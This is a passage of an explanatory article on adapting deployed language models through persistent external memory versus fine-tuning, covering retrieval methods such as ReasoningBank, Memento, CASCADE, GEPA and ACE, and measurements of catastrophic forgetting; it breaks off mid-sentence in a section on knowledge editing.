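# External memory versus fine-tuning for adapting deployed language models: forgetting, cost and privacy

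## What it means to adapt a deployed model without changing its weights

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its responses depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, first so that the model predicts text well and later so that it follows instructions and holds a conversation. When a developer deploys the model, or puts it into service, training normally stops, and all users of that version share the same weights. Engineers call a model in this state frozen.

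A deployed model may need information that was not available when it was trained, such as a shop's revised refund policy or an allergy that a patient mentioned in an earlier conversation. An operator can train the model further, which changes its weights, or leave the weights alone and keep the new information in an external store that the model reads when needed. Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning after their initial training, disagree about how far such a store can replace further training.

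### Training further, or changing what the model reads

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. In one form, the developer collects examples of good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A cheaper variant trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains two much smaller tables for each large table of weights and adds their product to the original. An adapter is a separate file, so an operator can attach or remove it.

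The other way to adapt a model is to change its context, the text it receives for a single response, including instructions, the conversation so far, and anything that software has fetched for it. Models can learn a task from the context alone, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given three customer complaints, each labeled with the right department, will usually route a fourth correctly with no change to its weights. This learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context.

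Most document collections are too big to paste in whole, so a search step first picks out the relevant passages. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a name introduced by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia, and called the generator's weights parametric memory and the index non-parametric memory.

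### A policy with two parts

It helps to write the deployed system down as a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible behaviour a probability. Let x be the task and y what the system does in response, including any tools it uses along the way. Let θ stand for the weights, and c for the harness, everything around the model that shapes its behaviour. The system is then

π(y | x; θ, c)

which reads: the probability of doing y on task x, given weights θ and harness c. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WHALE*, use almost the same notation, with h in place of c. Their harness takes in the system instructions, the descriptions of tools, the code that manages the context and runs the tools, and the rule for when to stop. Memory belongs in c as well. Fine-tuning moves the system from (θ, c) to (θ′, c). Writing something into memory moves it from (θ, c) to (θ, c′).

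Unlike the context, the harness persists across tasks. For each task, it assembles a context from some of what it holds.

*Harness evolution* is one name for editing the harness while θ stays fixed. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) states that this changes how likely the model is to take each action in a given situation, but not the policy's support, which is the set of actions the policy could take at all. Taken strictly, this rules out very little, since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. The useful reading is that a change in c, such as a good instruction or a well-chosen note, can bring out an ability the weights already hold but cannot add a new one.

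The weights and the harness also depend on each other. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), a model trained under one harness did worse when researchers froze its weights and moved it to a revised harness that made a higher score possible. After more training under the revised harness, it became the best agent tested. Kim and colleagues saw a similar dependence in a small model solving mathematics problems. Searching for a better harness gained almost nothing until they made a small weight update, after which the same search improved results. So knowing that an operator has left the weights unchanged is not enough to predict how the system will behave.

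### What counts as persistent external memory

Memory is only one part of c, and people use the word loosely. Persistent external memory, as the dispute with fine-tuning needs it, meets three conditions:

1. It lies outside the weights.
2. It survives the end of the session in which it was written.
3. It changes through use: what happens while the system is working alters what the store holds.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a commercial example, gives the company's Claude models a directory of files. When asked to help with a customer-service ticket, Claude first requests a list of the directory's contents and finds, say, a file of service guidelines and another on refund policy. It opens the guidelines and uses them to draft its reply. It can also create, edit and delete files, so what it records from one ticket is available for later ones. Claude requests these operations, and the operator's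 software carries them out on storage the operator controls, without changing θ.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a related idea, the agent with persistent state. Such an agent keeps its identity across sessions, has its own lasting state that it can change, and can use that state in later actions. The last requirement is also useful for defining adaptation, because a store that is never read does not change the model's behaviour.

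Three familiar techniques come close to the definition and miss it.

A long context does not meet the second condition because its contents are lost when the session ends, even though some models now accept a million tokens or more, enough for a shelf of books. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the options as layers. The weights take the most resources to update and give the most stable recall. External memory takes few resources to write but must be searched each time it is used. The context is the fastest to access and the most volatile.

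Summarising a conversation to free up space, which engineers call compaction, fails on the same condition. In Anthropic's *Compaction* the server writes a summary once the conversation passes a set length, 150,000 tokens by default, and drops everything before it. The equivalent from OpenAI is an encrypted item that carries the earlier state into the next stretch of the conversation, in a form that people are not supposed to be able to read. Either way the summary belongs to one conversation. Anthropic suggests running both features together on long jobs, with the memory files holding whatever has to outlast the summary. (A developer who saved the summaries and fed them into new conversations would have built a crude external memory.)

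Search over a fixed document collection doesn't meet the third condition, because nothing the system learns in use gets into the collection. The Wikipedia index that Lewis and colleagues used sat outside the weights and outlasted any session. They showed that replacing it with another index updates what the system knows, but a person has to replace it. In practice, a small change is enough to meet the condition. A help desk that adds each solved ticket to the collection its model searches has done so, perhaps without anyone noticing. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that adds to its own store can also add errors, or text that an attacker planted.

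### Four hard cases

A per-user adapter changes the model's weights, even though it is stored in a separate file, lasts between sessions, and changes with use. Suppose an operator trains a small adapter on each user's conversations and loads it when that user logs in. The model then computes with θ plus the adapter's weights, and only training can update the adapter. For this reason, Hou and colleagues class adapters with the parameters, and put memories, skill files and rule files in the harness. This seems the right place to draw the line. An operator can delete one user's adapter or text store without affecting anyone else's, but only the text store lets them open the file and remove a single fact, such as an allergy.

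Cartridges are harder to classify, because they are trained but leave the model's weights unchanged. When a model reads a document, it computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which it uses while writing its answer. These vectors make up the KV cache, which grows with the length of the document. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, tested whether a much smaller cache could replace the full text. They froze the model and had it generate a large set of synthetic conversations by asking and answering its own questions about the documents. They then trained the vectors of a short cache on these conversations until the model with the cartridge predicted the same next tokens as the model with the full documents. Training the cache to predict the raw text was simpler but worked less well, since the model could recite the text perfectly but do little else with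 it. With the synthetic conversations, cartridges matched the full documents in quality while using 38.6 times less memory, and one server could produce 26.4 times as much text per second when serving many users with different documents.

Cartridges are hard to classify as either memory or fine-tuning. Eyuboglu and colleagues call a cartridge an adapter, but it takes the place of the document's own cache and leaves the backbone unchanged. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) lists cartridges among the non-parametric methods in one passage and among the sparse weight updates in another. A cartridge enters the model as text does, through the cache, but is produced by training, as weights are. In its original form it also fails the third condition, because it compresses a fixed set of documents and adding a new fact requires another training run.

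A rewritten system prompt is the easiest of the four cases. The system prompt is the standing set of instructions at the start of every context, and some methods revise it automatically. GEPA, for example, has a model reflect on its failures and propose changes to the prompt, then keeps the versions that score best. The result is plain text that a person can read and revert. If the revisions draw on experience in deployment, all three conditions hold, and the prompt is an external memory with a single record. Like fine-tuning, an edit to the system prompt affects every response, whereas a store that fetches a few records per task affects only the responses that fetch them. Playbook methods, which keep a growing text of lessons in every context, also affect every response.

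Finally, some researchers build the memory as a second neural network beside the frozen model. In *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), a model that can see retrieved evidence teaches the second network a correction to add to the frozen model's scores for each possible next token, after which the system can work without the search. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, instead blend the two networks' predictions. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, see no reason why a memory has to be text, and count a system as memory if its designers gave it defined operations for reading and writing. That test is a fair way to sort architectures, but it is less useful for choosing between a store and fine-tuning. As with a text store, the main model stays unchanged and the module can be removed cleanly, but the module's contents are learned through training,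 and nobody can find a particular fact in it.

A text store leaves the original model intact and keeps each thing the system has learned in a record that a person can read, correct or remove. Adapters, cartridges and neural modules also leave the original model intact, but they do not keep what was learned in such records. The clearest rule is to count all trained numbers as fine-tuning, whatever file they are stored in, and to use the term "external memory" only for data that the harness reads into the context.

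### The case for external memory

People who prefer external memory to fine-tuning make four claims for it, and each has a serious objection.

The oldest argument for leaving the weights unchanged concerns forgetting. Training a model on something new can damage what it did well before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* argues that the problem persists because people put new knowledge into a single model's weights, and proposes a separate memory for fast adaptation alongside slower, steadier weight updates. Adding a record to an external memory overwrites no weights, but Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) object in *Harness Continual Learning* that a new record or revised skill can change what the system retrieves for an old question and so turn a right answer into a wrong one.

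The second claim is that an external store costs less and takes effect sooner than updating the weights. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) argue that learning from each experience as it happens would require such frequent weight updates that the computing cost and delay would be impractical. They work for Kioxia, which makes storage chips, so they have a stake in the answer. However, the model must process the text it reads from the store again for every response that uses it, and Eyuboglu and colleagues measured a 77-fold drop in one model's peak output per second as its context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

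External memory can also help with privacy. If personal data sits in labelled records on storage that the operator controls, the operator can restrict who reads them and delete them on request, which is very hard to do with data a model has absorbed into its weights. Ding and colleagues counter that a deletion typically changes the main store but leaves the same content in the summaries and search indexes that the system made from it.

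The fourth claim is that the model's general behaviour ought to stay as tested, because the weights that run are the ones that passed the developer's safety tests. Ding and colleagues object here too, arguing that this reasoning covers one episode at a time and fails once something the system retained months ago can be used to authorise what it does today.

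## How an external memory works, step by step

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and the shop cuts the time allowed for returns from 60 days to 30. Nobody gives the model the new rule. Its external memory holds dozens of tickets settled under the 60-day rule. A customer asks to return shoes bought 45 days ago, the model approves the return, and the shop's payment software rejects the refund because the 30-day limit has passed. For the next customer to get the right answer, the system has to record what happened, find that record at the right moment and put it into the context. When the rule changes again, someone or something has to correct the record.

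### Writing the record

Most systems write to memory at the end of a task, because only then do they know how it turned out. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* that this can be too late to help with the current task. Their method, StepLearn, draws lessons from individual steps and separates using a lesson in the current task from trusting it in later ones. In the refund example, the model should stop promising late refunds in the same conversation after the refusal. But the refusal may have had another cause (perhaps the shoes came from a clearance sale), and a wrong rule saved immediately would mislead the model in every later conversation.

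Unlike a benchmark, a shop often has no answer key to show whether a finished task went well. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read the log of each task and label it a success or a failure. On a set of web-shopping tasks, this judge was right 72.7% of the time. In simulations with judges of varying accuracy, task success rates were similar when the judge was right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest when its labels were perfect. This suggests that some labeling errors are tolerable when the memory holds general advice on how to approach a task. A misjudged refund ticket could do more damage, because the record would then state a false rule.

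The next choice is what to write. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) lists what earlier agents stored: trajectories (full logs of what an agent saw and did), reflections, rules, procedures and structured relations. The refund ticket could leave behind any of these:

- a raw log, with the whole conversation and the refused payment request
- a lesson: "Check the current return limit before promising a refund."
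- a rule: "Customers have 30 days to return a purchase, not 60."
- a program that takes the date of purchase and reports whether the shop will refund it

The log keeps everything, including any reason to doubt the conclusion, but it is long and the model has to work out the conclusion again each time. The rule is short and exact, but it becomes wrong when the shop changes its policy. The lesson still holds after the policy changes, but it helps only if the model can look up the current limit.

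ReasoningBank stores up to three lessons that the model writes after each task. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The model is instructed to write insights that carry over to other tasks and do not depend on one website or query. If it followed those instructions here, it would write "check the current limit" and leave out the number 30, which the next customer needs. This design is therefore better suited to an agent learning better ways to work than to one that has to learn a changed fact.

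Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, a memory system that stores lessons, on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shopping, forum, coding and administration sites. ReasoningBank raised success from 40.5% without memory to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A system that stored past logs instead reached 42.1% with Flash and 47.7% with Pro. All the memory systems in this comparison searched and added to their stores in the same way, so the gap between them comes from what they stored.

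Failed tasks are worth recording too, if the record explains what went wrong. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures. A competing method that extracts reusable workflows fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it included failures.

### Finding it and putting it in the context

Most stores find records by meaning, using an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector d for each record when it saves it. When a new task arrives, it computes a vector q for the task and compares q with every d by cosine similarity:

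cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖) = Σᵢ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σᵢ qᵢ² · √Σᵢ dᵢ²)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "Can I still send back this jacket?" have the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). The store holds a refund ticket at (0.6, 0.8, 0), a late parcel at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and a forgotten password at (0, 0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so each record's score is the sum of the products of its entries and the question's, which gives 0.96, 0.64 and 0.36. Top-k selection ranks the records by score and keeps the k highest. With k = 1, the model receives only the refund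 ticket. With k = 2, it also receives the late parcel, which doesn't help answer the question.

ReasoningBank computes a record's vector from the task that produced it, not from the lesson it stores. The refund record's vector therefore comes from "return shoes bought 45 days ago". The same request in other words should retrieve the record, but a request to exchange a gift after six weeks may not, even though the same rule applies.

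Retrieving more records does not solve the problem. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank's success rate was 39.0% with no memory, 49.7% with one past experience in the context, and 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with two, three and four. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but milder pattern in an agent that researches questions on the web. Its scores rose up to four retrieved cases, then levelled off or fell slightly as the number increased to 32. The refund example suggests one reason. The old tickets that the shop settled under the 60-day rule are as similar to the new question as the corrected ticket is, so a larger k retrieves them too.

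Most systems insert a record by pasting it into the prompt. ReasoningBank adds the title and content of each item to the system prompt and tells the model to discuss before each action whether to use the item, so the model can ignore a bad match if it notices one. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) gives the decision to a small controller outside the model. After a cosine search, the controller takes nine numbers summarising the results as input and picks an action, such as pasting the chosen experience into the prompt. Feedback from each task adjusts its later choices. The controller in *Memory as a Controlled Process* also learns during deployment, and it chooses an operation without an extra call to the language model.

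### Revising it or dropping it

ReasoningBank only adds records to its memory. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept it this simple so that any gain would come from the content of the records, and they left merging and forgetting to future work. In the shop, the 60-day tickets would stay in memory permanently.

Zhou and colleagues describe two other systems that do remove records. Mem0 has four explicit operations: add, update, delete and do nothing. MemoryBank uses a forgetting schedule that lets old records of little use fade and strengthens facts that matter to the user. The refund rule needs an update, which replaces 60 with 30. Fading is riskier in a shop, where a rule about recalled products might go unused for a year and then matter a great deal.

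A system can also test a revision before saving it. In the method of Kang and colleagues, a model proposes several new versions of one part of the harness, such as a prompt. The system tries each version on current validation tasks and on "historical anchors", which are tasks kept from earlier, and saves the best version that passes. This guards against a fix that breaks something else. When a rule changes, though, somebody has to update the anchors. Otherwise an old ticket that approved a refund on day 45, which is now the wrong answer, will count against the correct revision.

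### Learning which record to fetch

Cosine similarity can't tell a 60-day ticket from a 30-day one, but the two tickets lead to different results. A refund is refused when the model reads the old ticket, but not when it reads the new one. Memento, an agent built by Zhou and colleagues, learns from such results. In this agent, a planner model breaks a question into parts, an executor model works on each part with tools such as web search, and a "case bank" stores past tasks for the planner to consult.

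They describe the agent as a memory-based Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a standard model of acting step by step. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule P for how likely each next state is, a reward R, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Zhou and colleagues add a memory space, the set of all possible lists of past cases. Each case is a triple (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ) of the task, the plan the agent tried and the reward it got. At every step the agent retrieves a case m from its bank M, the language model reads the case and the task and writes a plan, the environment returns a reward, and the agent appends the new triple to the bank, whether it succeeded or failed. The agent's behaviour is then

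π(a | s, M) = Σ_{m ∈ M} μ(m | s, M) · p(a | s, m)

Here p is the frozen language model and μ is the case-selection policy, which assigns each stored case a probability of being retrieved. Since p never changes, learning updates only M and μ.

To choose well, the agent needs to know what each case is worth. Let Q(s, M, m) be the reward it can expect if it retrieves case m in state s. Zhou and colleagues maximise reward plus α times the entropy of μ, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, so that the agent does not settle too early on a few favourites. The best policy under that objective is

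μ*(m | s, M) = exp(Q*(s, M, m)/α) / Σ_{m′ ∈ M} exp(Q*(s, M, m′)/α)

If the 30-day ticket has a value of 0.9, the 60-day ticket 0.5, and α is 0.2, the policy picks the 30-day ticket 88% of the time. As α approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

The working system is simpler than the theory. It treats the whole plan as a single decision, so Q only has to predict whether the task will succeed. A small two-layer network does this from the task and the case, using its own parameters φ. After each task, training adjusts φ to reduce

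L(φ) = −r log Q(s, m; φ) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, m; φ))

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Say the network gave the 60-day ticket a 0.7 chance of leading to a correct answer. If the refund goes through, the loss is 0.36. If the payment software refuses it, the loss is 1.20, and the update pushes the estimate down. After enough refusals the old tickets sink in the ranking, although they never leave the bank. When it retrieves, the system takes the K cases with the highest Q and does not draw at random.

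Memento combines external memory with fine-tuning, under the rule that trained numbers count as fine-tuning. Its case bank is an external memory that a person can read and edit, and its selector is a tiny trained network outside the language model.

Zhou and colleagues tested the agent with and without its case bank on three benchmarks. F1 measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the reference answer. Partial match uses a language model to check whether the two agree in meaning.

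| Benchmark | Without case memory (F1 / partial match) | With case memory (F1 / partial match) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level academic questions | 22.2 / 17.4 | 26.7 / 24.4 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 81.0 / 89.7 | 84.7 / 95.0 |
| DeepResearcher, seven sets of open questions | 59.9 / 72.2 | 64.2 / 78.9 |

For the last row, Zhou and colleagues report 66.6 and 80.4 with memory, which are unweighted averages over the seven sets. Their figures without memory weight each set by its number of questions. The table weights the figures with and without memory this way, which reduces the F1 gain from 6.7 points to 4.3.

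The evidence for learning which record to fetch is weaker. Over five passes through the DeepResearcher questions, the agent without case memory rose from 78.65% to 84.47%. With cosine retrieval it ended at 84.85%, and with the learned selector at 85.44%. There were only about 3,000 questions, so the case bank filled quickly and later passes had little to add. Memory helped more on unfamiliar questions. After storing cases from four of the question sets, the agent gained 4.7 to 9.6 points on the other three.

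Two of Memento's most quotable results give little evidence about the effect of its memory. On GAIA, a test of long tasks with many tools, it scored 87.88% on the validation questions, counting the best of three tries, and 79.40% on the hidden test questions. But Zhou and colleagues report no GAIA run without the case bank. Memento also beat research agents that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning, but it ran on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, while those agents ran on a model with 7 billion weights.

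Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, offer a better comparison. CASCADE is in effect Memento's successor, with two of the same researchers behind it, and its main addition is deliberate exploration. Always taking the highest Q has a drawback: a new record that the network happens to rate low may never get the chance to prove itself. CASCADE treats retrieval as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a system picks one option at a time and sees the reward for that option only. A fixed embedding model draws up a shortlist. A second network, the reranker, reads the question together with each shortlisted case, turns the pair into a vector f, and scores it as

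score = w · f + α √(fᵀ A⁻¹ f)

The term w · f estimates how likely the case is to lead to success. The matrix A summarizes the pairs the system has already tried, so the square root is large for pairs unlike any of them. The shop's first 30-day ticket would score higher just because it is new. Feedback from each task updates w immediately and the rest of the reranker at intervals.

CASCADE also has a guarantee about regret, the total shortfall against ideal answers over T tasks. Guo and colleagues split regret into a coverage gap (the bank holds no case good enough) and a retrieval regret (the bank held a better case than the one retrieved). The coverage gap closes as the bank grows, and the reranker reduces the retrieval regret, so the average shortfall per task tends to zero. The argument assumes that the chance of success for a given question and case is fixed. That assumption fails when,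 for example, a shop changes its refund rule, and agents do run into trouble on changing streams of tasks.

CASCADE also differs in storing only successes, which Guo and colleagues name as a limitation. In the refund example, the broken promise that revealed the new rule would train the reranker but would not be stored.

The experiments separate what the bank contributes from what learned selection contributes:

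| Task (success rate, %) | No memory | Cosine retrieval | Learned retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento: DeepResearcher, fifth pass | 84.47 | 84.85 | 85.44 |
| CASCADE: multi-step questions, Wikipedia search | 35.36 | 45.94 | 50.06 |
| CASCADE: multi-step questions, live web search | 50.63 | 53.29 | 66.51 |
| CASCADE: querying hospital records | 20.75 | 44.02 | 55.76 |

In the hospital task, much of the early failure came from calling the database's functions incorrectly, and a case bank can supply worked examples of correct calls. Learned retrieval helped less on twelve simpler tasks, raising the average from 63.76% to 66.68%.

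On those twelve tasks, Guo and colleagues also trained an adapter by reinforcement learning, using the same frozen model (Qwen3-32B) and the same yes-or-no feedback. CASCADE beat the adapter on nine tasks and came close on the other three, where it also did better once it retrieved four cases at a time. This is evidence in favor of memory, but only against one training method. Guo and colleagues left the adapter out of the longer, multi-step tasks because training it there cost too much. With the smallest model, which has 4 billion weights, every method failed at recommending medication, including the adapter, because there were no successes to learn from.

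### Keeping one text instead of many records

A playbook needs no search, so the model sees the 30-day rule for every customer, including the one with the gift. The hard part becomes editing the playbook.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the prompt itself. It starts with a plain prompt and a set of example tasks that a program can score. In each round, it takes a prompt from a pool and runs it on a small batch of tasks. A language model then reads the logs, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and proposes new instructions. If the new prompt scores higher on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set.

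GEPA is unusual in how it chooses which prompt to revise next. Always revising the best prompt can stall progress, so GEPA finds the best prompt on each validation task and drops any that another prompt matches or beats on every task. It then picks one of the rest at random, favoring each in proportion to the number of tasks it leads. A prompt that is mediocre overall but best at refunds can still be chosen. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. It needs scored examples, so a single refused refund would not be enough to start it. Someone would first have to assemble test tickets with the right answers under the new rule.

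When a model rewrites the whole text of its memory, it can lose useful information. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that maintained a playbook for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email. At step 60 the playbook was 18,282 tokens long and the agent scored 66.7. At step 61 the model condensed the playbook to 122 tokens and the score fell to 57.1, below the 63.7 the agent scored without a playbook.

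The ACE method keeps its memory in a playbook, a list of short bullets, each with an identifier and two counters for how often it helped or did harm. A model acting as Generator does the task and flags the bullets that helped or misled it. A Reflector reads the log and draws lessons from it, and a Curator turns those lessons into a few bullets. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, adding new bullets at the end and updating old ones in place, so no model ever rewrites the whole playbook. Periodically, a clean-up step compares the bullets by their embeddings and removes duplicates.

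After the refused refund, the harm counter on "customers have 60 days" would go up, and a new bullet would give the limit as 30 days. The clean-up step is risky here because the two bullets differ by only one number, so their embeddings are very similar, and removing the wrong one would restore the old rule.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on AppWorld, using the same model throughout. The average score was 42.4 with no adaptation, 46.4 with GEPA and 59.4 with ACE. ACE still reached 57.2 without correct answers to learn from, because it could learn from failed code and error messages. In a task that involved labelling terms in financial documents, it had neither correct answers nor signals of that kind, and it scored 67.3 while learning as it worked, against 70.7 for the unassisted model. A shop whose payment software reports refusals is therefore in a better position to use ACE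 than one whose only signal is whether the customer stopped writing.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) criticizes the fixed routine of generating, reflecting and curating as only one of many possible procedures. In its method, one agent improves the procedure while another follows it to build the context. The resulting contexts range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

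### What the products do

Commercial memory systems follow the same cycle with simpler parts. Anthropic's memory tool needs no embeddings because Claude picks files by name. Claude also decides when to write. In the shop example, it might open the refund policy file after the refusal and change 60 to 30, or it might finish the ticket without writing anything. Developers can add consolidation between sessions, sometimes called "dreaming", in which a model rereads the store, merges duplicates and corrects outdated entries.

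Consumer assistants show users less of how their memory works. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, with short saved notes that users could read and delete in the settings. In April 2025 it let ChatGPT also draw on a user's past conversations, but this feature has no comparable list of records for the user to check. Google let Gemini refer back to earlier chats for paying subscribers in February 2025, and that August it began to make learning from past chats the default. Anthropic added memory to Claude's own apps in September 2025, starting with business customers, as a summary that users can view and edit.

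## Why updating weights makes models forget

Fine-tuning a model on a new refund rule can make it worse at answering questions about passwords, because many of the same weights help it answer both. This is called catastrophic forgetting. An external memory stores the refund rule and the password instructions in separate records, so correcting one leaves the other unchanged.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, demonstrated this forgetting with simple addition. They trained a small neural network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. After one round of the second set, it could no longer answer the first. In a second experiment, the network easily learned two lists of word pairs when they were mixed together. When it saw one list after the other,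 it lost almost all of the first at a point where human subjects still remembered half. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, notes that researchers generally credit this paper and one by Ratcliff with bringing the problem to the field's attention.

### What a training step does to an old task

Write L_A for the model's loss on task A, a number that falls as its answers improve, and L_B for its loss on task B. The gradient ∇L_B is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast L_B rises as that weight increases. A training step on B moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇L_B, where η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. For small steps, the effect on the old task is

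L_A(θ − η∇L_B) − L_A(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The step on B improves A if the dot product on the right is positive and makes A worse if it is negative. Ordinary training on B never computes ∇L_A, so nothing prevents steps that harm A.

Suppose the model has a single weight w, with L_A = (w − 1)² and L_B = (w + 1)². Training on A brings w to 1, where L_A is 0 and L_B is 4. Training on B with η = 0.1 then moves w to 0.6 in the first step and to 0.28 in the second. At 0.6 the gradients are −0.8 for A and 3.2 for B, so the formula predicts that the second step will raise L_A by 0.26. The actual rise is 0.36, because the step isn't very small. Training continues until w reaches −1, where L_B is 0 and L_A has risen to 4.

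Penalising movement away from the old setting, w = 1, can only lower L_A by raising L_B, since no value of w suits both tasks. If training minimises L_B + (w − 1)², it stops at w = 0, where both losses are 1. Tripling the penalty stops it at w = 0.5, where L_A is 0.25 and L_B is 2.25.

With a second weight, L_A can stay (w₁ − 1)² while L_B becomes (w₁ + w₂ + 1)², and both losses are 0 at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. But plain training on B from (1, 0) lowers both weights by the same amount at each step and ends at (0, −1), where L_A is 1. Penalising changes to w₁ alone, the only weight that task A depends on, leads training to (1, −2) instead. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this idea. It estimates how much each weight matters to the earlier tasks and penalises changes in proportion.

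Language models have billions of weights, so settings that suit both the old tasks and the new one probably exist in most cases. But when a model is trained only on the new task, nothing steers it towards those settings.

### How researchers measure forgetting

Researchers still use a measure from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. A model learns T tasks in order, and after each one the researchers test it on all T. The accuracy matrix R collects the results: R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the model learned it:

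BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) Σᵢ₌₁ᵀ⁻¹ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)]

Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on refunds, then deliveries, then passwords, with these invented accuracies:

| After training on | Refunds | Deliveries | Passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 90 | 40 | 35 |
| Deliveries | 72 | 88 | 38 |
| Passwords | 60 | 80 | 92 |

The score on refunds fell from 90 to 60 and the score on deliveries from 88 to 80, so backward transfer is (−30 − 8) / 2 = −19 points, where a negative value means forgetting.

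Backward transfer means little by itself, because a model that learns nothing scores 0, which indicates no forgetting. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, networks learned to read handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated to a different angle. A single network that learned the tasks in turn, with five passes over each, ended with 43% accuracy and a backward transfer of −40 points. Using a separate small network for each task gave a backward transfer of 0 but only 67% accuracy. The single network reached 89% accuracy when it trained on all the tasks shuffled together.

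Their method, GEM, applies the dot-product test directly. It keeps some examples from each old task and computes their gradients before every step. If the planned step has a negative dot product with any of these gradients, GEM replaces it with the closest step that has no negative dot products. GEM matched the 89% reached by shuffled training, with a backward transfer of −2 points.

The matrix does not measure what a model could do before the first task. A language model has most of its abilities by then, so researchers also test fine-tuned models on general benchmarks.

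### Early evidence from language models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five writing tasks in turn, from simplifying text to composing headlines, then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. LLaMA-7B's score fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, and BLOOMZ-7.1B's from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended near the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options. Within the BLOOMZ family, the relative loss grew from 9.5% at 1.1 billion weights to 18.4% at 7.1 billion, perhaps because the larger models had more knowledge to lose.

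Luo and colleagues also concluded that broad instruction training beforehand protects a model from forgetting, but their evidence is mixed. Alpaca, an instruction-trained LLaMA, lost about half as much on MMLU as LLaMA did, but BLOOMZ, the instruction-trained BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM.

Adapters reduce forgetting by limiting how much training changes the model. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code. The model then averaged 54.5% on three older reasoning benchmarks with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with a large LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning did better on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, scoring 26.3% compared with 22.4% for the adapter.

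An adapter's trade-off between learning and forgetting can vary with the training data. When Biderman and colleagues trained on programming questions with answers, a large adapter matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. When they trained on mathematics, it gave almost no protection against forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters usually forget less even when they fit the new task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates.

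Knowledge editing is more targeted. It finds the layers that seem to hold a fact and rewrites only those, for instance to change a return limit from 60 days to 30. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made long series of edits, one fact at a time, to two models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights.

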